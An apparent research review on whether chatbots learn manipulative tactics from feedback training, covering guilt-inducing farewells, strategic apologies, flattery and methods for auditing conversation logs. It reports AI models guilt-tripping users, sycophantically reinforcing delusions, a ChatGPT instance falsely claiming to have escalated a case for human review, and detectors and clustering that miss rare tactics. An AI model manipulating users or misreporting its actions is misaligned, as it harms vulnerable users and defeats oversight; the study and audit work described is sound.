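Interviews suggest that chatbots' emotional appeals can affect people in longer relationships with them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. When one man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another woman had decided to delete her app, but said the companion's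 farewell "made me second-guess everything."

These people responded with care and reassurance, whereas most of the strangers who replied to Jessie again did so only out of politeness. The interviews can't establish how common this is, because the sample of 16 was small and Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their AI relationships. But they do show that an experiment with a new chatbot may miss the users most susceptible to guilt.

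These results suggest that rewarding a chatbot when the user sends another message would favour guilt over a neutral goodbye, and would favour the hint much more. Rewarding it for high ratings or for users staying with the app might well discourage guilt. In the last experiment, the claim of hurt raised people's intention to speak badly of the app from 35 to 62 out of 100, their belief that the company was liable from 58 to 76, and their belief that it deserved to be sued from 17 to 31. The app was imaginary, so participants were predicting their reactions, and users attached to a real app might react differently.

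The hint had none of these drawbacks. In the podcast interview *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing this tactic, though they often recognise guilt and coercion. They do notice it to some extent, since they rated all five messages as more manipulative than the neutral one. According to the HBS AI Institute announcement, curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. Still, training a chatbot on continued conversation seems more likely to produce teasing hints than pleading, and a detector built only to find guilt would miss those hints.

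### What could have produced the guilt

The test of the six apps shows what their chatbots write, but not whether it comes from training, a prompt, a character's description or imitation of human writing. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random. Such apps let users create characters, so users' descriptions may account for some of the pleas. The researchers name optimisation, developers' prompts and fine-tuning as possible causes and leave the question open.

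Flourish shows that a companion app need not plead with users to stay. But it differs from the other apps in purpose, business model and probably instructions, and any of these differences could explain why it didn't plead.

The mix of tactics is weak evidence against training on engagement as the main cause. The two most common tactics produced the fewest extra messages, while the hint, the most effective tactic, was only the fourth most common. If the apps had trained their models to get as many messages as possible after a goodbye, the hint should have been more common. Chai also had the lowest rate of the five apps, even though Irvine and colleagues had selected its replies two years earlier by predicting whether users would continue the conversation. But feedback training builds on what a model already writes, so a common tactic can remain more common than a more effective one that started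 out rarer. Chai may also have changed its system since then.

In the most extreme case from Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a possessive companion on Character.ai threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to end their relationship. A user had created the companion and based it on a book character with a mental illness. That user's description of the character is at least as plausible a cause of the threat as anything the model learned in training.

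### Which apologies people prefer

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of a chatbot's apology affects approval when the correction stays the same. In the study, 162 people read scripted chats between a chatbot and a user called Alice. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, cited a paper that didn't exist, or suggested nursing or teaching to Alice after she said she liked solving problems. Alice objected each time, and participants chose between two apologies, both followed by the same successful correction.

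There were three types of apology. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry." An explanatory apology added a cause, such as a failure to account for the time zone. An empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might have affected the user.

People preferred explanatory apologies overall and for the wrong reservation time. For the biased career advice, they preferred empathic apologies, and some felt that blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented citation, no type was significantly more popular than another. The rote apology ranked last in all three cases, though not always by a significant margin.

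These choices have the same form as the pairwise preferences that developers use to train reward models. Since the correction was identical, a reward model trained on them would learn to score the wording of an apology separately from the quality of the correction. Training could therefore produce polished apologies without better corrections.

Explanatory apologies were the most popular type, and about half of the people who chose one said they appreciated the explanation. But they could not check whether it was true, and a language model may not be able to identify the cause of its own mistake. If raters reward any plausible explanation, training could teach a model to invent one.

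Some people dislike effusive apologies. Of those who rejected an empathic apology, about 14% complained of unnecessary information, and smaller numbers found the apology grovelling, patronising or insincere. But people who enjoyed chatting casually with AI were more likely to choose the empathic apology, and the odds rose by about 15% with each extra point on a seven-point scale of enjoyment. A model that could recognise such users might therefore learn to apologise warmly to them and briefly to everyone else.

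Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that assistants with long-term memory could tailor their apologies in this way. That could be considerate, since it would spare people who dislike gushing. It would also make strategic apology harder to detect, because differences between users would no longer be suspicious on their own. An investigator would have to check whether the users who received the warmest apologies received equally good corrections.

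Every chatbot in the experiment apologised, every correction succeeded, and participants judged a mistake that had happened to someone else. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will forgive a wrong answer if the apology is warm enough. A more direct test would vary both the apology and whether the correction succeeds, then ask the person affected to rate the reply.

### Apologies and the actions that follow

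When a chatbot apologises and then fails again, a transcript rarely shows whether the chatbot could have done better. A game avoids this problem because the model can freely choose either of two moves. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives none and the other receives 10. Defecting always lowers a player's own penalty, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

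Each of four models played against a copy of itself. The researchers told the two players what had supposedly happened in the previous round. Each player then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's decisions, both chose their next move.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. After exploiting the other player and apologising, they cooperated in 96% and 99% of cases respectively. There are too few cases where they exploited the other player without apologising for a comparison. The table shows what the other two models did in situations where they apologised only some of the time.

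| Model | Previous round | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | It alone had defected | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both had defected | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Only the other player had defected | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Both had defected | 49% | 94% |

Claude was more likely to cooperate after apologising if it had done something wrong, but less likely if it had not. Mistral was more likely to defect again if it apologised. It also apologised when it had been exploited. In the 30 games with no history beyond that exploitation, both copies of Mistral apologised and then defected every time.

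The chatbot apologizes here without being at fault and without repairing anything, but this doesn't fit the idea that it is soothing an annoyed user. A player that has just exploited its opponent got the best possible result and has no obvious reason to be annoyed. The apology looks more like a habitual response to a bad outcome, perhaps copied from human writing, than an attempt to win forgiveness.

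Confusion may explain some of the broken promises. In one game Claude proposed that both players choose the cooperative option and then defected. In another it described defection as cooperation, which suggests it had mixed up the two moves. The models chose when to apologise, so the table doesn't show that apologising changed their next move.

In a second experiment, models could back up an apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty. Mistral did so in all 30 games in which it had exploited the other player, but it cooperated afterwards in only 18. GPT-5.5 did so in 29 of 30 games and cooperated afterwards in all 29. Taking on some of the penalty was therefore a reliable sign of repair in GPT-5.5 but not in Mistral.

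No people took part in these games, and Ufeoshi and colleagues did not compare differently trained versions of a model, so their results can't show whether feedback taught any model to make empty apologies. The results do show that the same words can predict repair in one model and further defection in another, so investigators should judge a model's apologies against its own later behaviour.

### Training a model to be forgiven

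A model could learn to apologise strategically if its training rewarded it for calming an angry person. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment with this kind of reward. In a quarter of its 2,222 scenarios, the model's character has made a mistake, such as forgetting a partner's anniversary. A simulated user replies to each message and updates two scores, one for negative emotion and one for trust. The model's reward depends mostly on the final scores and partly on how they change after each turn.

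The designers evidently foresaw that a model might learn easy ways to be forgiven, so they told the simulator, "Do not accept apologies or solutions too quickly". A single kind sentence should not sharply reduce anger, vague niceties should win over an angry user only slowly, and a repeated strategy should lose its effect after two or three uses. Without these instructions, a simulated user that forgave easily would have rewarded any model that apologised often.

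The instructions make a bare apology less likely to score well, but they don't ensure that the model keeps its promises. In one example, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit. Before training, the model repeats the policy until the customer is angrier than at the start. After training, it asks what went wrong, then says it will log a request to fix the product and apply a credit for the wasted time. The customer calms down, and the conversation's score rises from −0.81 to +0.38.

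The trained reply is more considerate, and a real company might be able to offer the credit. But the exchange is a role-play, and the simulator rewards the promise whether or not a fix or credit follows. Similarly, the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained earned high ratings by confirming bookings it had not made. Telling simulated users to demand something concrete may teach a chatbot to make empty promises instead of empty apologies, unless the environment also checks whether the promises are kept.

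Training raised the small model Qwen3-8B's average score from −22.4 to 22.4, where zero means the user ended up roughly as they began. The score combines comfort, firmness, repair and rapport, so it doesn't measure how much the model's apologies changed. Counting apologies and checking promises in the conversations from before and after training would show that.

### Flattery and the wish to return

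There is stronger evidence that people reward chatbots for flattery than for guilt or apology. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

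These effects concern endorsement more than warmth. An assistant can get a high validation score on ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy, without misleading people about their conduct, because the score largely reflects warmth.

Chen and Hiniker's interviews show how users can come to want to return to a companion chatbot. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that backing away was a way to protect herself and "actually a very smart thing to do." She then trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often. Another woman said she went back to her companion because it would always side with her against her boyfriend. A man with autism found it comforting that his companion claimed to be autistic too and to have had the same trouble with its family, and he thought the app was worth the $40 it cost.

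The first of these cases resembles timed flattery, because the praise came just after the user had admitted a weakness. But one reply can't show that the praise was timed, since the companion might have praised everything she wrote. None of the studies in this section compares the rate of praise after such admissions with the rate elsewhere.

Several participants said their companions got better at validating them over time. This could happen without the model learning from feedback. One woman explained that her app kept records and used them to personalise its replies. If an app adds details from old conversations to the prompt, the same model can flatter a user more precisely in the third month than in the first. Comparing the model's replies to the same message with and without the stored details would show how much of the improvement came from memory.

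Indirect evidence suggests that feedback can change what a model does at different points in a conversation. Before training on EIBench, Qwen3-8B's replies grew steadily longer, from an average of 78 characters on the first turn to 161 on the eighth. After training, they were longest on the third turn, at 130 characters, and then shortened. The reward did not include length. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much praise the replies contained, but the change in length makes it more plausible that a model could also learn when to praise.

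Of guilt, apology and flattery, flattery is the only tactic that controlled experiments with simulated users have traced to feedback, although the evidence from real people's ratings is mixed.

| Tactic | Evidence that it occurs | Evidence that people reward it | Evidence that feedback training caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt induction | About 8% of replies to goodbyes from five companion apps, in De Freitas and colleagues' test | More messages in the short term, but a stronger intention to quit | None in these studies; characters, prompts and copied text remain possible causes |
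| Strategic apology | Apologies without fault or repair in games (Ufeoshi and colleagues), and after correct answers (Sharma and colleagues) | People prefer some wordings when the correction is the same (Ashktorab and colleagues) | None that isolates feedback; EIBench's designers guarded against the incentive |
| Flattery in general | Many tests and interviews | Greater trust and willingness to return, though not among all users | Strong with simulated users, mixed with real ratings |
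| Timed flattery | Single cases, such as praise after an admission of weakness (Chen and Hiniker) | One user's account of growing trust | None in these studies |

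## What studies of real conversations have found

Conversation logs show what people discuss with an assistant in ordinary life and how it responds, whereas in an experiment researchers choose the situations a model faces. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied harmful influence in a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study, was also first author of the 2023 paper on what crowdworkers reward.

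### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The researchers looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, leave them with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what users value or what they do afterwards. They did not look specifically for manipulation.

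Reality distortion potential arises when Claude confirms doubtful beliefs or invents information. In some conversations, it answered users' claims that they were being watched and persecuted with "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let Claude decide what is right or wrong, and action distortion potential arises when they let it make personal decisions for them, such as what to write to a partner. The researchers also rated how vulnerable users were, how attached to and dependent on Claude they were, and how far they treated it as an authority.

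A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little to do with these questions, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on each scale, from none to severe. The table shows approximate rates for the whole sample, taken from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
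| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

Rates varied greatly by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (9.5% in Anthropic's summary), but in less than 1% of those about software development, the most common topic.

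When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by validating what the person already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation. Anthropic stresses that users actively ask for verdicts and scripts and are "not being passively manipulated". That describes the transcripts fairly, but it doesn't rule out a learned tactic. A model trained to agree more readily would produce the same transcripts, because it can agree only with users who propose something.

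The three distortion scales don't measure apologies, guilt or the timing of praise, so a guilt-inducing goodbye like those in the farewell audit of companion apps might not raise any of the scores.

To check Opus's labels, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level as the person for 74% of them and came within one level for 96%. Coming within one level is fairly easy on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would do so for every rating except "severe".

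The 50 conversations also came from user feedback, and the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases. The check therefore can't show how often Opus mistakenly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. If Opus did so once in 2,000 conversations, mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion rate. Haiku's screening makes such mistakes less likely, but in a separate test it discarded almost 12% of the conversations that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

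### How users rated these conversations

Users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on Claude.ai share the conversation with Anthropic. The researchers ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations collected this way between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across topics.

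This is some of the most direct evidence from a live product that users approve of potentially harmful conversations. Training on these ratings without correcting for this could favour whatever those conversations had in common. But the study compared different conversations, not different replies to the same user. People who seek validation may rate more generously, and might also have given a more balanced reply a thumbs-up.

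The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted against their values, which they called "actualized" disempowerment. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The measure itself partly explains these low ratings, because regret was one of the signs used to classify the conversations. Ratings were also low for actualized value judgement distortion, but this result is less reliable because the researchers had found no confirmed example on which to test that classifier.

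Thumbs-down ratings can help developers detect advice that users regret, provided those users return to the same conversation to complain. They are much less useful for detecting false beliefs, because users who hold those beliefs don't know that anything has gone wrong.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies, as users appeared to. They wrote 360 prompts likely to invite such replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more replies made little difference to disempowerment. On these prompts, the reward model didn't strongly encourage the behaviour, but it did little to prevent it.

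The test also relied on a model to grade replies, and that model sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten asked Claude to decide what to do next. Two replies advised eating and then returning to work. The grader labeled only the more commanding one as disempowering, since the other told the user that the decision was theirs. Some people would find the more commanding reply more helpful.

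### Why the rates rose

In the feedback data, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the releases alone probably don't explain the increase, which unfolded over several months. A growing share of conversations about personal matters doesn't fully explain it either, because rates also rose within the high-risk topics.

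The people who gave feedback may have changed. As models make fewer obvious errors, fewer users send feedback about failed code or wrong facts, so a larger share of the feedback comes from personal conversations. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined across generations of its models, which makes it less likely that the models simply became more flattering. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same conversations to the older and newer models.

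### Clio and the limits of clustering

The study used Clio, a system that lets researchers examine conversations without reading them (*Clio*, 2024). A language model first describes some aspect of each conversation, such as the user's request, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters, removes clusters that contain few conversations or users, and summarizes the rest. Another model then checks the summaries for identifying information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from these summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size.

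Clustering can reveal things researchers did not anticipate. Sharma and colleagues built a classifier to find users who treated Claude as an authority, sometimes calling it "Master". The clusters showed that it had also flagged users who demanded that Claude call them "Master", a mistake that a score alone would not have revealed.

Clustering could easily miss a targeted tactic. If a model used the tactic in only 30 conversations, a minimum cluster size of 50 would exclude them. Even in a larger cluster, the summary might omit the order of events, such as whether praise came before or after a complaint. Sharma and colleagues also found that summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts. Their study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether Claude's treatment of a particular user changed over weeks.

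### Sycophancy when users push back

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked what they should do in their personal lives. The researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 that asked for this kind of guidance. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The researchers checked a small subset of the classifier's labels by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

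Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. The comparison can't show how much of this difference, if any, comes from Claude giving in under pressure, which Anthropic suggests may result from training it to be helpful and empathetic. Users also push back more often in conversations about relationships, where sycophancy is more common, and a longer argument gives Claude more chances to be sycophantic.

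Anthropic then used these patterns of pushback to write artificial training conversations. To test the new model, Claude Opus 4.7, researchers had it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Its sycophancy rate on relationship questions was half that of Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so the company doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new data. The test is useful for comparing models because it holds the user and the earlier conversation constant.

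### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed individual users over time in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They ran automated classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence and the assistant's use of pet names. They compared heavy users of the voice mode with a random sample of other voice mode users.

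The researchers tested each classifier on only a small set of examples, but the results broadly matched users' survey answers. For instance, people who called ChatGPT a friend were more likely to have conversations that the classifiers flagged as emotional.

Phang and colleagues found that, among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier for emotional use, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. These signs of emotional use stayed steady or declined for most users but increased for some. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives had caused the increase.

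The researchers therefore also ran a 28-day trial, which 981 people completed. They randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voice personalities. The more engaging voice used more emotional language than the neutral one, but its users did not necessarily use more of it themselves. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less by the end. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as the reverse.

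### The Brooks transcript

A single long transcript can show a sequence of events that large studies miss. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Their exchange runs to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed it with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

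When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. The chatbot promised to "escalate this conversation internally" for review. After Brooks expressed doubt, it assured him that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it claimed the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start such a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

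These replies resemble a strategic apology, because ChatGPT offered an upset user a remedy that never came. They also resemble the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues' model learned to give. But ChatGPT may have lacked information about what it could do and written what a helpful support worker would say.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A later reply encouraged him to give problematic answers a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down would have recorded his disapproval, but only after he had spent weeks believing what ChatGPT told him.

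Adler then analyzed the transcript with classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. These rates suggest that routine monitoring could have flagged the conversation early. OpenAI would also need the rates for ordinary conversations to judge how useful such monitoring would be, since a classifier that flags most friendly replies would raise far too many alarms.

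### Logs from people who reported delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on similar evidence from 19 people. The researchers recruited them through a survey, referrals and a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, which was behind the sycophancy episode of April 2025.

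The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did. Google's Gemini 3 Flash applied these labels to every message. The researchers checked 560 of its decisions. Its agreement with the human majority, corrected for chance, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans.

The model agreed with people far less on some labels. Its agreement was only 0.08 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities. That label would cover the false promises to Brooks, so using the model alone would be a poor way to count false promises in chat logs. The model also flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but human reviewers confirmed only 82.

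The paper says in one part that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. This count includes messages that summarised what the user said to signal understanding, which made up 36% of chatbot messages and can be ordinary good listening. More worryingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. These statements may have kept people talking, or they may have come up mostly in conversations that people already found absorbing. In either case, training that rewards longer conversations could reinforce such statements.

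Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so their 19 logs can't show how common delusional conversations are or whether the same chatbot treated other users differently. They warn against using their labels to identify such conversations, since many of the labelled behaviours also occur in harmless chats.

### What users notice

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people describe sycophancy online. The researchers used 73 search terms to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

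Users most readily noticed repeated praise at the start of replies. Some proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and others compared its answers with those of another chatbot. A few asked again while pretending to be someone else, which is a rough test for targeting, though one person can't learn much from a few attempts.

Many people disliked the flattery, but some who were isolated or dealing with trauma welcomed it. The researchers estimated that 1.4% of the discussion was about addiction and 0.26% was about an inflated view of oneself. Those figures come from counting words in posts found with the search terms, so they don't measure how common these problems are among ChatGPT users.

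Self-report is particularly weak evidence about covert tactics. A search for complaints about flattery finds only users who noticed it, and others may miss a well-timed compliment because it seems sincere. Users also see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether the assistant treats others differently. They can also misremember. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as flattering. If the user meant April 2025, when OpenAI released its sycophantic update, this is almost the reverse of what happened.

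Investigators can still learn about a conspicuous change from user reports, as the rapid reaction to that update showed, but users are much less likely to report a tactic that works on them.

### Who can see the evidence

The studies by Anthropic and OpenAI can estimate how often a pattern occurs, but their methods reduce each conversation to a few labels. The Brooks transcript and the donated logs preserve the exact words and the order of events, but they can't establish how often other users have the same experience. Investigators could combine the two approaches by finding a suspicious sequence in a donated log, then measuring its frequency in a random sample. This still wouldn't show that feedback training caused the sequence, because none of these studies compared versions of a model that differed only in their training on feedback.

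Researchers outside the companies have three main sources of logs. The public WildChat dataset contains conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a version that runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and records which model answered. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that WildChat doesn't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, partly because heavy users dominate it.

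People can also request their data under European privacy law and donate it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories and could include the list of replies they had rated. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) extended this approach to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users. The ratings are especially valuable because they would let outsiders check whether people reward apologies or praise in their own conversations.

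Finally, users can donate transcripts, but these often lack important context. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used transcripts from Replika and Character.AI that did not include the characters' configurations, so researchers can't tell whether a character's description called for what it wrote.

Companies can link conversations to ratings, user histories and model versions, although privacy rules and limited storage restrict them too. Anthropic had to use feedback data for its historical analysis because it keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. Companies also decide what to publish, and Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that they are more inclined to release findings that reflect well on them. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers through secure repositories.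 To trace a tactic to feedback, those researchers would also need the model checkpoints and a record of which ratings the company used in training.

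## How to audit conversation logs for rare, targeted or timed tactics

An auditor who has logs, ratings and checkpoints can look for a learned tactic by finding where, when and with whom it occurs, and then testing whether feedback training made it more common. Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, but apparently never all of them on one assistant.

| Step | What the auditor does | Evidence so far |
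|---|---|---|
| Define | Describes each tactic by signs visible in the transcript | Tested: people agree well on some narrow definitions and poorly on broad ones |
| Sample | Draws random users and conversations, plus extra ones that look suspicious | In daily use for social media posts; a proposal for chat tactics |
| Label | Has a judge model mark each reply | Tested often, with very uneven accuracy |
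| Check | Has people label some of the same replies | Standard, though often on small or unrepresentative samples |
| Estimate | Corrects the rate of flags for the judge's errors | Tested on posts and quiz answers; a proposal for manipulative tactics |
| Test for targeting | Changes one trait of a user and compares the replies | Tested with simulated users; a proposal for real users' stored histories |
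| Test for timing | Lines up conversations by an event | Tested for goodbyes; a proposal for complaints and rating requests |
| Compare checkpoints | Gives the same prompts to the model before and after feedback training | Tested, but rarely with user feedback as the only difference |
| Test what earns approval | Compares ratings with and without the tactic when answers are equally good | Partly tested on preference data; a proposal for ratings in logs |

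### Definitions that people can apply

A good definition should let two people label the same transcript the same way without guessing what the model intended or how the user felt. "The assistant makes the user feel guilty" is a poor definition because the feeling isn't in the text. "The assistant answers a goodbye by claiming that it will be hurt or lonely if the user leaves" is much easier to apply. An auditor should record separately whether the reply apologises, how long the apology is, whether the assistant had made a mistake, and whether its next attempt works, rather than try to label an apology as strategic in one step.

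Two studies suggest how much agreement between raters depends on the definition of a tactic. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) had seven people judge 553 conversations in which language models wrote both sides. Three people each labelled the same 100 conversations. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.61 on whether the chatbot was manipulative at all, but only 0.23 on guilt-tripping, which the study defined as making someone feel guilty for not wanting to comply. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025), a study of farewells, agreement between the two raters was at least 0.91 for every app. But those raters also had an easier job, because they read a single reply to a goodbye, while the *ChatbotManip* conversations averaged over 700 tokens.

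An auditor working from a list of definitions can also miss tactics that nobody has thought of. Few people would have listed premature goodbyes before Meta's model began to overuse them. Before labelling anything, the auditor should therefore compare successive checkpoints to find which words, phrases and clusters of behaviour became more common.

### How accurate detectors are

Contro and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce people's labels. The table shows results on selected labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best overall score of the large models.

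| Label | Agreement between people | Share of flags that were right | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any manipulation | 0.61 | 87% | 96% |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 60% | 70% |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 48% | 91% |
| Gaslighting (making users doubt their own judgement) | 0.38 | 69% | 57% |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 47% | 49% |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 58% | 64% |

The figures in the first row look impressive partly because most of the prompts had asked for manipulation. The reported rates imply that people judged roughly 70% of the conversations manipulative, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right about 70% of the time. They also imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless conversations. In a real product, the share of manipulative conversations could easily be as low as one in 500, and then fewer than 1% of the flags from a detector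 with that error rate would be right. Contro and colleagues conclude that the detectors aren't ready for real-world use because false alarms would far outnumber the true cases.

Detectors do even worse at naming techniques in *MentalManip* (2024), a collection of labelled film dialogue. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) compared four ways of prompting a language model to recognise them. For denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation, no method found more than 14% of cases, and at most 26% of any method's flags were correct. Film characters don't talk like chatbots, so these figures may not carry over to chat logs.

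Newer judges sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, chance-corrected agreement was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators and 0.76 between annotators. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how assistants respond when users disagree, reports agreement of 0.52 between judge and annotator and 0.54 between two annotators when labeling what became of the disputed claim. A better judge would probably not help much in the second study, because people can't apply the label consistently either.

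Having several people label each reply would let an auditor report clear cases separately from disputed ones. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the judge did better where people agreed more.

A judge can also miss most failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring customer-facing agents in a live product caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations that did contain failures. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true failure rate.

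### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 2,000 of a million conversations contain a guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye. The judge flags 80% of these conversations (its sensitivity) and 1% of the others (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic present | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Tactic absent | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,580 | 988,420 | 1,000,000 |

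Only 14% of the flags are correct, even though the judge is far better than most of the detectors just described. Making it catch every case would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 62%. For the same reason, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) adjust their labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives in their work at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, as they describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

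If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate from the flags:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the flag rate is 1.158%, so the true rate is (0.01158 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.002, or 0.2%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for judge models.

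For rare tactics, the formula is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. An auditor who believed that rate to be 0.9% instead of 1% would estimate that 0.33% of conversations contained the tactic, while one who believed it to be 1.2% would get a negative estimate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever there are fewer flags than expected false positives. To measure the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 conversations that don't contain the tactic.

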